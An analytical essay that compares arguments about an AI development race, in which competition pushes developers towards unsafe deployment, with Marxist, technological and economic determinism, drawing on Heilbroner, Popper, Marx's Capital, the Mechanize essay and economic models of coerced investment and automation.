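# AI race arguments compared with Marxist and economic determinism

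## The race argument about AI and the theories it resembles

A race argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that competition between developers, or between states, will lead them to deploy unsafe AI systems even if they would prefer caution. Each developer may want to test its systems thoroughly and know that its rivals want the same, yet competition still produces a result that none of them chose. Some writers on AI risk respond by calling for regulation and treaties, while others urge their own country to move faster so that the more careful competitor wins.

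Social theorists made claims of this form long before AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Economic determinism is the view that economic structure or incentives determine what people and institutions do. Both have a long history in and around Marxism, and historians, economists and philosophers have raised many objections to them. Whether those objections also count against the race argument depends on its details.

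### The argument step by step

An early full statement is that of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety for a general audience. They divide the sources of AI catastrophe into four and call the AI race the "environmental/structural" one, to separate it from malice, from accidents and from what goes wrong inside the AI systems themselves. With "developer" standing for companies and states alike, the argument runs:

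1. Safety work costs a developer time or money.
2. A rival that skips this work gains on a developer that does it.
3. A developer that falls behind loses what it cares about.
4. So developers will deploy unsafe systems, whatever they would prefer.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely largely on other industries for evidence that safety work sets a firm back and benefits its rivals. Ford, losing sales to imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing hurried an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, with inadequate testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. These cases show that firms under competitive pressure sometimes take fatal shortcuts. They don't show how often this happens, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose cases in which people died, and competing firms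 that kept up their standards have no disaster to report. The 2023 evidence about AI itself mostly concerns executives' attitudes. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced a race when his company launched its AI search engine that February, and another Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

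The loss from falling behind is clearest in war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who expect a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they hand weapons or weapons research over to AI, and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. If going ahead removes the danger of defeat and the leaders weigh each loss by its probability, they will go ahead whenever they think defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 divided by 0.99). The figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance of defeat were 20 percent, the leaders would go ahead only if they thought defeat was more than half as bad as extinction.

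A developer may also care about safety itself. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and took on a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which came to think that it, too, had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a case of good intentions giving way to competition. The same premise can also support racing on purpose. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead, partly because a country with a lead can use some of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed Washington would want to use its lead that way.

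The premises also appear, in economic terms, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and may revise them after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. One of the 24 risks in the study was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Interpreting the results, Saeri, Graham and colleagues describe a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large.

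The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand, though. A rival that would gain by skipping safety work might still not skip it, and a law, a treaty or wary customers could take the gain away. The argument also requires that each developer's loss from falling behind outweigh the harm it expects from its own unsafe system. A determinist fills these gaps by adding that competitive pressure always prevails, while a more cautious author leaves them open. The same four lines can therefore be used to make claims of very different strength.

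### Pressure, likelihood and inevitability

On the weakest reading of the race argument, competition gives developers a reason to cut safety work, though other reasons may outweigh it. On a stronger reading, competition makes unsafe deployment likely. On the strongest, unsafe deployment is inevitable, whatever developers want or decide.

Rendall and colleagues, who write about the United States and China, hold the pressure version of the argument. They write that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage "could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners". They add that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, though less easily between sovereign states than within one. They also think it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing, and point out that Washington has loosened its export controls on advanced chips, allowing some sales to China under conditions.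 They worry that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. If so, belief in a race argument could help make its conclusion true.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describes competitive pressure between companies. One company cuts its testing to release sooner, which improves its own expected market position and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their testing to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but all are "investing less in safety than they would prefer". The chapter states this without hedging, but the prediction is modest, because companies that invest less in safety than they would like could still be investing enough to avoid a disaster.

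All three strengths appear in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its introduction describes pressures that "could drive us to deploy AIs in unsafe ways". In the section on companies, even firms that want to take more care are "likely to be swept along by competitive pressures". A few pages later, the safety values of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Some of this may be style, since the paper warns that it uses imagery and simplifies. But the passages can be consistent, because a single company's good intentions might be hopeless while the competition lasts, and governments might still be able to change the competition. The paper recommends safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, and calls the risks "not insurmountable". On this reading, the outcome is inevitable only if the competition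 continues as it is, and much depends on whether anyone can change it.

Experts in the Delphi study estimated, on average, a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The estimate fell to about 7 percent if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The 16.6 percent figure does not measure the experts' confidence in the race argument, because someone certain that competition would lead to unsafe deployment might still think that most unsafe systems will do less than catastrophic damage.

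The fall to 7 percent is more telling, because experts who thought the outcome was fixed would have had no reason to lower their estimates. Even so, Saeri and colleagues caution that different experts may have imagined different efforts, and that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall. They add that the panel, which was partly self-nominated, may be more worried than experts in general, and that its members are not experienced forecasters. The estimates can support the limited conclusion that these specialists take the pressure seriously and do not regard the result as settled.

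### The older theories

Marxists usually start from a page in the preface to Karl Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), where he summarised the guiding principle of his studies, later known as historical materialism. Marx wrote that people who produce things together enter into relations that are "independent of their will". These are the relations of production, meaning who owns and controls the means of producing, including other people's labour. They correspond to a stage in the development of the forces of production, which are the tools, machines, knowledge and labour power that a society has at its disposal. Together the relations form the economic structure, on which rises a "superstructure" of law and politics, with matching ways of thinking. As the productive forces grow, the relations that used to help them grow eventually become "fetters" on them.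 A period of social revolution follows, in which the economic foundation changes and the superstructure sooner or later changes with it. Marx's interpreters disagree about whether he was a determinist.

A century later the economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took up a much blunter sentence from Marx's earlier book *The Poverty of Philosophy*: "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked why technology develops in the order it does, and how a machine gives a society its social relations. He answered that technology follows a roughly fixed sequence. He also argued, with some caution, that a technology shapes the organisation of work because it needs a workforce with certain skills and a certain kind of supervision, though it shapes the politics around it much less surely. He called this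 "soft determinism", a phrase from the philosopher William James, meaning that a structure strongly shapes outcomes without fixing them. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays on the debate that followed, reports that historians who look closely at where technologies come from mostly find them to be social products, open to democratic control.

Functionalist social science, influential in anthropology and sociology for much of the twentieth century, explained a practice by its benefits to the group that has it. A functionalist might say, for example, that a ritual survives because it holds the community together. Explaining why something exists or persists by its benefits is called functional explanation. Because the benefit comes after the practice, there must be a feedback mechanism by which the benefit makes the practice appear or persist. The philosophers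 G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster later disagreed about how much one needs to know about that mechanism. The claim that companies neglect safety because neglect helps them grow is also a functional explanation.

### Which determinism the race argument involves

The race argument is mainly a form of economic determinism, because its conclusion depends on competition. If only one company could build advanced AI and had no prospect of rivals, the race argument would give no reason to expect unsafe deployment, even though the technology was the same. A monopolist might still be careless, but that would be a separate reason to expect unsafe deployment.

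Different rules may change how competitors behave even when competition continues. Drug companies compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, yet they rarely compete by cutting safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who reject inadequately tested drugs, to heavy liability, and to patients and doctors who prefer proven medicines. The comparison is loose, because a drug trial tests one product for a stated use and a general-purpose AI system has no such limit. Still, it suggests that rewards and penalties matter more than the fact of competition. The race argument is economic in the broad sense that incentives are supposed to determine what competitors do. Those incentives need not be profit, since a state may race for military security.

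The race argument still contains some technological claims. One is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, which Rendall and colleagues state without qualification. If careful systems were as quick to build and sold better, competition would favour them. Hendrycks and colleagues make another, arguing that AI speeds up combat until human commanders can no longer keep pace, so that each use of AI creates a need for more of it. The assumption that somebody will soon build whatever one developer declines to build also relies on a view about how technology advances. Heilbroner likewise mixed technological and economic determinism. He thought that machines have their greatest power over history under capitalism, where the market leaves technical change largely undirected.

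### When an old objection still applies

An objection to an older theory applies to an AI race argument only where both rely on the same step to explain how a structure is supposed to produce an outcome. Resemblance to a disputed theory is not enough to refute the argument. It could use Marx's vocabulary throughout and still be correct, or avoid that vocabulary entirely and repeat his mistakes.

Heilbroner raised a difficulty for Marx's hand-mill sentence. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but used much the same industrial technology as old-fashioned capitalism, so the technology alone cannot have determined who owned the machines. This counts against the claim that technology determines the social order, but the race argument does not rely on that claim. The old objection to functional explanation, that it needs a mechanism, can still apply to arguments about AI. It applies in full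 if an author explains unsafe AI by its usefulness to the industry and never describes how that usefulness brings about the unsafe practice.

The force of an objection also depends on how strong a claim it targets. One careful developer that holds back and still prospers is a counterexample to the claim that competition makes unsafe deployment inevitable, but only weak evidence against the claim that competition creates pressure. Proponents of the race argument can also reply to objections inherited from an older theory, and their replies may be better than those its defenders had.

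Five steps can lead from a competitive structure to an unsafe outcome, and few authors keep them apart.

1. Order of invention. Technologies arrive in a more or less fixed sequence, so that a developer who refuses to build something only changes who builds it.
2. Compulsion. Competition confronts each firm as an outside force that it must obey, whatever its owner wants.
3. Strategic choice. Each party works out what its rivals are likely to do and chooses the unsafe option, although all of them would prefer that everyone held back. The chain of matching cuts in Grey and Segerie is of this kind.
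4. Functional explanation. Unsafe practices exist or persist because they benefit the firms or the system that has them.
5. Selection. Careful firms shrink or disappear and careless ones grow, so the population changes even if no firm ever changes its mind. When Hendrycks and colleagues write that platforms without addictive formats lose influence, or lose out altogether, to platforms that have them, they are relying on this step.

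## Does technology follow a fixed order?

Some AI race arguments depend on rivals building whatever one developer declines to build. They therefore rely on the idea that technologies arrive in a fixed order, each soon after earlier ones make it possible. Heilbroner defended a cautious form of this idea in 1967. In October 2025, the founders of an AI company defended a much bolder form using largely the same evidence.

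### Heilbroner's sequence

Heilbroner believed that technology had "one and only one grand avenue of advance". A society had to pass through the age of the hand-mill before it could reach the steam-mill, and through the age of electricity before it could reach nuclear power. He applied this only to societies that want to develop a technology of production. He also distinguished the discovery of a machine from its use. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, centuries before anyone ran a mill on steam.

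Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question, so he offered three pieces of evidence that he called suggestive. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as if they were working along one frontier of knowledge. Technology also seems to make no sudden leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, its development seems predictable, in that many scientists would be willing to describe in general terms what technology will be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

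Heilbroner conceded that this was far from proof. The absence of leaps is weak evidence because most series of events look gradual once the outcome is known, and he admitted that advances look incremental "particularly in retrospect". On predictability, he referred readers to a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts. He added that forecasters of his day predicted what technology would do rather than which machines would do it.

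He found firmer support in two constraints. One is the stock of knowledge, since people can hardly build what nobody yet understands. The other is material competence. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get the large iron cylinders they needed for a useful steam engine cast accurately enough for a piston to fit. Many industries have to change together before a new technology works, and that requires capital, which accumulates slowly.

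These constraints set an earliest date for an invention but no latest date, as Hero's engine shows. The race argument requires a latest date, because its conclusion depends on a rival building the same thing soon.

Heilbroner also claimed that technology shapes the organisation of work. Late medieval production needed craftsmen who could work at home or in a small workshop, at varying hours. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept to a timetable that the owner enforced by switching the machinery on and off. Supervision also changed, from a master and his man to managers and their men. Heilbroner warned against attributing such changes to machines alone. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, contrary to the engineers' claim that the typewriter had brought women into offices. Designers also adapt machines to the wages and schooling of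 the people who will run them. The race argument doesn't depend on Heilbroner's claim, which concerns how people organise work around a machine and has no bearing on how carefully a company tests one.

Heilbroner then listed three qualifications to the theory. First, invention is a social activity that some societies pursue and others neglect. The classical Chinese had great technical skill in some fields but made little use of it in production. Second, societies steer invention by what they reward. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but failed to take root in either for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Third, a new technology has to suit existing conditions, and labour-saving machines find few buyers where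 labour is cheap. With these qualifications, he treated technology as something that both influences society and is influenced by it, and no longer as the prime mover of history.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a far stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives" have, to a first approximation, already fixed the future of civilisation, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the bottom. They think AI agents that replace human workers entirely are one of the inevitable outcomes.

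Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence matches Heilbroner's. Both essays cite the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Heilbroner also cites a sceptic, whereas Barnett and colleagues give three examples of multiple discovery instead. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

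In Barnett and colleagues' argument, the constraint of knowledge is a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. The constraint of material competence is computing power. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They make no point like Heilbroner's about predictability, although their whole conclusion is a prediction.

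They also cite civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, monarchs and tax officials. Heilbroner had suggested something similar in a footnote about the parallel growth of science in Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West, but called it a very uncertain question. Those cultures borrowed from one another, so the Aztec comparison is the better test.

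The two essays differ most over incentives. Heilbroner argues that rewards vary from one society to another, which is a reason to think that people can steer technology. Barnett and colleagues argue that incentives are unavoidable and help to fix technology's course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of AI forecasting, argues that determinism rightly draws attention to hard limits such as energy but understates how far institutions and interests shape technology. Legislatures cannot change physical limits, but they regularly change incentives, so Barnett and colleagues need a separate reason to call incentives unavoidable. The reason they give is a history of failed attempts at control.

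They also have a commercial interest in the argument, since their essay closes by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable" by joining the company. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check which cases they chose. To their credit, they argue separately that full automation is desirable, because it would bring abundance and medical cures. The two claims are independent, so someone who expects automation to be a catastrophe could still accept the fixed order, as pessimists about the AI race sometimes do.

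### What multiple discovery can show

A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out inventions that only one person made and possible inventions that nobody made although the parts were available. Without a count of these, the list cannot show how common simultaneous invention is, whether it has three cases or three hundred. Such lists also favor famous cases, because patent disputes leave many records. People remember Bell and Gray partly because so much money depended on which of them came first.

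Defenders of the pattern reasonably reply that rivals drop the work once one inventor publishes, so many discoveries credited to one person would otherwise have had a second discoverer within a few years. That is probably true of much modern science. But if every discovery credited to one person counts as a multiple discovery that publication cut short, no historical record could be evidence against the pattern.

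Even an unbiased list would support a narrower conclusion than Barnett and colleagues draw. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other, but they could draw on the same published chemistry and hope to sell to similar industries. Their case suggests that people with the same knowledge and rewards tend to find the same things. It doesn't show that the knowledge and rewards had to be the same. In a footnote, Heilbroner quoted S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner used the count to show that inventions for one purpose arrive in clusters. It also suggests that when the time comes for a function, inventors have many ways to provide it, whereas Barnett and colleagues hold that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

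The most detailed criticism of the comparison of civilisations comes from Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI to work on behalf of individual people, so he too has a commercial interest in his argument. He points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people can push carts themselves. Either way, knowing the principle of the wheel was not enough to produce carts. If the lack of animals was the reason, the case illustrates Heilbroner's qualification that a technology has to suit the conditions around it.

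Drago also considers the reply that Mexico adopted the wheel in the end, since Mexico City is now full of cars. But cars reached Mexico from societies that had already invented them, so they are evidence of diffusion and don't show that the Aztecs would have developed the cart unaided. He adds that the claim that every useful technology will eventually appear can't be disproved, because it gives no date. Timing also matters in a race, because a rival who will build the same system in five hundred years gives a developer no reason to hurry.

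### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

Governments sometimes hold technologies back, and Barnett and colleagues try to explain the obvious cases. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they say, because coal, oil, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price. They think nuclear weapons are the better test, because the weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They also cite failures such as Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed in the 1990s. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", though governments may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

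The claim that people cannot hold back decisive technologies is narrower than the claim that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses. Drago objects that it has also become unfalsifiable, because anyone can say that a technology people held back was not decisive. The objection succeeds if determinists use the outcome to decide which technologies count as decisive. To avoid it, they have to name the decisive technologies in advance and then see whether people hold them back.

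Nuclear weapons look decisive by any such test, and their history is mixed. Scientists built them within a few years of learning how. Yet Germany and Japan have the industry to make them and have none, governments have cut the world's stockpile far below its Cold War peak, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Germany and Japan rely on American weapons, which partly substitute for their own. That would defend the rule about invention, but governments would still have considerable say over who has the weapons, how many there are and whether anyone uses them. Barnett and colleagues' list of failed controls also leaves out controls that worked for a long time. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although anyone who learned the secret stood to make a fortune.

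The explanation of nuclear power has another gap, because whether a substitute exists can depend on whether somebody paid to develop it. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which for a long time could not compete with coal and oil. Governments and investors supported it while it was unprofitable, and it now competes on cost. He hopes that AI tools that assist people might similarly become good enough to compete with systems that replace them. The analogy is uncertain because solar panels and coal plants both deliver electricity, whereas nobody yet knows whether assistive tools can deliver what full automation would. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee it. But if people can partly choose which substitutes exist, an observer cannot tell from today's market which technologies humanity is unable to refuse.

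Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They answer that cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This is partly persuasive, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up and no one knows how closely a great scientist's clone would match the original's success. But "centuries" seems too long, since a state that thought cloning worked could have its first adult clones within a generation, not much longer than some weapons programmes take.

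If the rule covers only technologies whose advantages come quickly, full automation has to be one of them for the rule to apply. Yet Barnett and colleagues write that AI will assist human workers in the short run and that systems which replace them will win in the long run. Unless that long run is quite short, their reason for exempting cloning might exempt full automation too. And whether or not countries can avoid a technology forever, cloning shows that nearly every country can leave a feasible one alone for a generation. People who want time to make AI safe would welcome a delay that long.

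### Popper on trends and prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general objection to Marx and others who claimed to know where history was heading, a belief he called historicism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Natural science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these.

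Popper also thought that historicists mistook trends for laws. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend describes one stretch of history and may stop when circumstances change. He gave the example of Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which he said we should hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population (*The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*). He faulted historicists for being unable to imagine the conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear.

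The rule about overwhelming advantages is conditional, which makes it easier to defend than a prophecy, but the conclusion that little can stop full automation is unconditional. To reach that conclusion from the rule, Barnett and colleagues must assume that future governments will be no better at acting together than the ones that failed to control encryption. Governments might improve, perhaps with the help of AI. It is fair to doubt that they could do so within decades, which may be all the time available, but that doubt is about speed, and the trend still depends on its conditions.

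Popper's best-known argument is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences history and nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow. Applied strictly, this argument seems to rule out both Heilbroner's sequence and the Mechanize version. But a forecast can be right about what a technology will do without predicting how it will work. In 1967, someone could have predicted that machines would one day translate between languages without any idea of how they would do it. Popper's argument is strongest against forecasts of the method, and much of the danger from AI depends on the method, because how a system works affects whether engineers can understand and correct it.

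According to an article on Mises Wire, some defenders of Marx reply that he described tendencies and did not make unconditional predictions. People who argue that competition makes unsafe deployment likely can give the same reply, but those who call it inevitable cannot.

### Rival readings of history

The dispute over Mechanize is typical of a wider one. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or surpasses humans across many tasks) will transform society are mostly about history and how technology changes. They call those who expect transformation "transformationalists" and divide them into strong ones, who think it inevitable, and weak ones, who think it probable. Some skeptics dispute the forecasts, while others doubt that anyone can make long-range forecasts at all.

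The longest-running quarrel they describe is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in technology's past, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. Both fit curves to the past, and both can go wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of the population, though he said the figure was only notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and rising. Optimistic forecasts have failed too. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output in the 1900s and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. These curves are what Popper called trends, and nobody is sure what conditions they depend on.

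Fisher and Severini also trace how competition entered the argument. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, declared in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming, a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1993 he added a mechanism: superintelligent machines would be worth so much that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. That inevitability would come from people's beliefs rather than from a tech tree, which gives governments and companies a reason to examine the evidence carefully before acting on those beliefs.

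### From invention to unsafe deployment

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that somebody will build AI able to do every human job, it does not follow that anybody will deploy it unsafely. Technologies could be invented in a fixed order while their timing, form and safeguards still varied, and the danger of an AI system depends on all three.

Even if inventions come in a fixed order, the time between them can vary. If twenty years rather than two separated a powerful AI system from its successor, researchers would have ten times as long to study the first system before they had to deal with the second. Barnett and colleagues allow that people can delay a technology, and they care about timing because they want AI's medical benefits sooner.

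The form technology takes is open wherever the same knowledge permits more than one next step. Drago accepts that nobody could have invented cyberdefence before the internet, but sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. Deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply to Mechanize, accepts technological determinism but rejects Mechanize's conclusion, because an inevitable outcome can be reached in better or worse ways. It holds that Britain was bound to lose its empire, yet Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

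The Mechanize essay makes its largest concession on safeguards. If governments can regulate the use of a technology that they cannot prevent, they may be able to require tests before release. Unsafe deployment is then inevitable only if regulators are certain to fail.

A determinist could argue that the order of invention is itself a source of danger. Engineers may be unable to work out how to control a system until it exists, in which case the safeguard has to come after the danger. This is plausible for AI, and it is the strongest support that a fixed order can give the race argument. But it implies only that a dangerous system will exist for a while before anyone knows how to make it safe. Its owner could keep it in the laboratory during that time, much as Hero's engine stayed out of the mills for reasons unrelated to whether it could turn. To conclude that the owner will release it anyway,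 the race argument has to show that competition creates too much pressure to wait.

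## Competition as an outside force on each firm

Karl Marx made a similar argument about factory hours in *Capital Volume One* (1867). He described English employers who kept adults and children at work for 12 hours a day or more, and he thought they were damaging their own interests as a class. Overwork shortened workers' lives, so industry had to replace them sooner, which seemed to give employers a reason to accept a normal working day. But new workers kept arriving from the countryside and abroad, and no single owner paid for the ones he wore out. Marx compared owners to speculators in a stock swindle, who all know the crash will come and hope it will fall on a neighbour.

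Marx wrote that overwork has little to do with the "good or ill will" of any one employer. Under free competition, the laws of capitalist production confront every owner as "external coercive laws". Even a kind owner will run long hours, because he would otherwise lose to a cruel one. Marx did not think this made overwork permanent. He wrote that capital is reckless of workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", and noted that some pottery firms had petitioned for a legal limit on hours.

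### How a cheaper method spreads

In a later chapter of *Capital*, Marx gives an example in shillings of 12 pence each. A worker makes 12 articles a day. The materials cost six shillings and the worker's wage is five, and the articles sell for a shilling each, so the employer keeps one shilling a day. Then one employer finds a way for his worker to make 24 articles a day, from 12 shillings' worth of materials and for the same wage. He has to lower his price to sell twice as many, so he charges tenpence. He now takes in 20 shillings a day and keeps three.

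Marx does not work out what happens to the rivals, but it can be calculated from his figures. A rival who keeps the old method and matches the price of tenpence takes ten shillings for the 12 articles each worker makes in a day, spends eleven, and loses one. As more firms adopt the new method, the price falls towards ninepence. At ninepence, a firm with the new method keeps one shilling a day per worker, the same as before the method was introduced, while a firm with the old method loses two. The first employer gains for a while, but the others gain nothing by following him except staying in business. Marx also argues, in *Wage Labour and Capital*, that this process does not stop, because each round of new machinery leads to another.

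Long hours can spread in the same way. Marx quotes London bakers who sold bread at full price and complained to a parliamentary committee about rivals who undersold them by getting 18 hours' work for 12 hours' wages. The new machine reduces the labour needed to make each article, whereas overwork saves the employer money partly because the employer does not pay for the harm to the worker's health. Skipping safety tests on an AI system is more like overwork, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company.

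The evidence in *Capital* is mixed on whether owners had to overwork their workers. Factory inspectors wrote that the profit from breaking the law on hours tempted many owners more than they could resist, and one owner told an inspector that ten extra minutes a day would earn him a thousand a year. He could have obeyed the law and made a little less money. The slump of 1857 and 1858 is better evidence of compulsion. The inspector Leonard Horner reported that owners had given up 122 mills in his district and left 143 standing idle, yet illegal overwork continued in other mills. An owner who saw his neighbours closing had reason to think he might be next. The London bakers are evidence against compulsion, because those who charged the full price were still in business when they complained.

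### Investing out of fear

In Marx's account, rival firms respond to a price that has already fallen. The American economist James Crotty described firms that act before the price falls. *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (Crotty, 1993) used the term "coerced investment" to try to explain how American goods-producing industries had invested over the previous fifteen years. *The Intellectual Odyssey of James R. Crotty* (Orhangazi and Dymski, 2023) traces his work to both Marx and John Maynard Keynes.

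*The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility, and Competitive Regime Shifts* sets out the assumptions of the theory he developed with Jonathan Goldstein. Nobody can know the future, or even the probabilities of different outcomes. A firm that has built a plant can rarely sell it for what it cost, so most investment is irreversible. Managers, who are not the owners, want the firm to grow over the long term and stay financially sound. How much they invest depends on the profit they expect, how fragile the firm's finances are, and how intense the competition is.

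When competition is mild, the first two considerations can make managers cautious, because a costly plant that fails may sink the firm. When competition intensifies, caution is also risky, because a firm with old equipment may be unable to match its rivals' prices. Managers may then invest even though they expect a poor return. Crotty and Goldstein call this an "invest-or-die" relation between competition and investment. They also argue that firms change what they do when the competitive regime shifts, meaning the prevailing character and intensity of competition in an industry. Competition therefore compels firms more at some times than at others, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than Marx's.

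John Ganz, a political writer, applied this theory to AI in his newsletter Unpopular Front. A company may think the technology is overhyped, too expensive, or likely to leave the industry with too much capacity, but still see staying out as riskier if its rivals are spending billions. This plausibly explains why companies that doubt the returns build data centres anyway. It also means the pressure depends heavily on what managers believe. If two companies each invest only because they expect the other to, their own fear creates the danger, and better information about each other's plans could reduce it.

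### The AI Layoff Trap

Ganz called *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a paper by two economists, "just Marx's concept of coercive competition put in the language of conventional economics". The paper is about automation and does not discuss safety. Its question is why firms would replace workers with AI even if they could all see that laid-off workers buy less and every firm's sales would suffer.

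The model has *N* identical firms in one industry, and each decides what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. It also reduces demand for the industry's goods by *ℓ*, because the displaced worker recovers only part of the lost income from a new job or benefits and would have spent part of the rest on those goods. All the firms sell the same amount at the same price, so they share this loss equally. The firm that automates the task keeps all of *s* and loses only *ℓ*/*N* in demand.

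Suppose automating a task saves a firm 3 and reduces total demand by 10, with the loss split equally among all firms. With five firms, the one that automates bears 2 of the loss and comes out 1 ahead. With two firms, it bears 5, which is more than it saves, so it keeps the worker. A firm automates only if the number of firms is greater than *ℓ*/*s*, the demand loss divided by the saving. Here that is three and a third, so firms automate when there are four or more of them. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per task when there are five firms and AI is easy to introduce.

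| | The other four keep their workers | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates | +1 | −7 |
| This firm keeps its workers | 0 | −8 |

The firm is better off by 1 if it automates, whatever the others do. All five therefore automate, and each ends up 7 worse off than if all had kept their workers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each party leaves all of them worse off when they all make it.

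In the full model, some tasks are harder to automate than others, so firms automate only some of them. They still automate more than would maximise their joint profit, and the gap grows with the number of firms. In an example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's goods, and 30 percent of lost income is replaced. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of demand itself.

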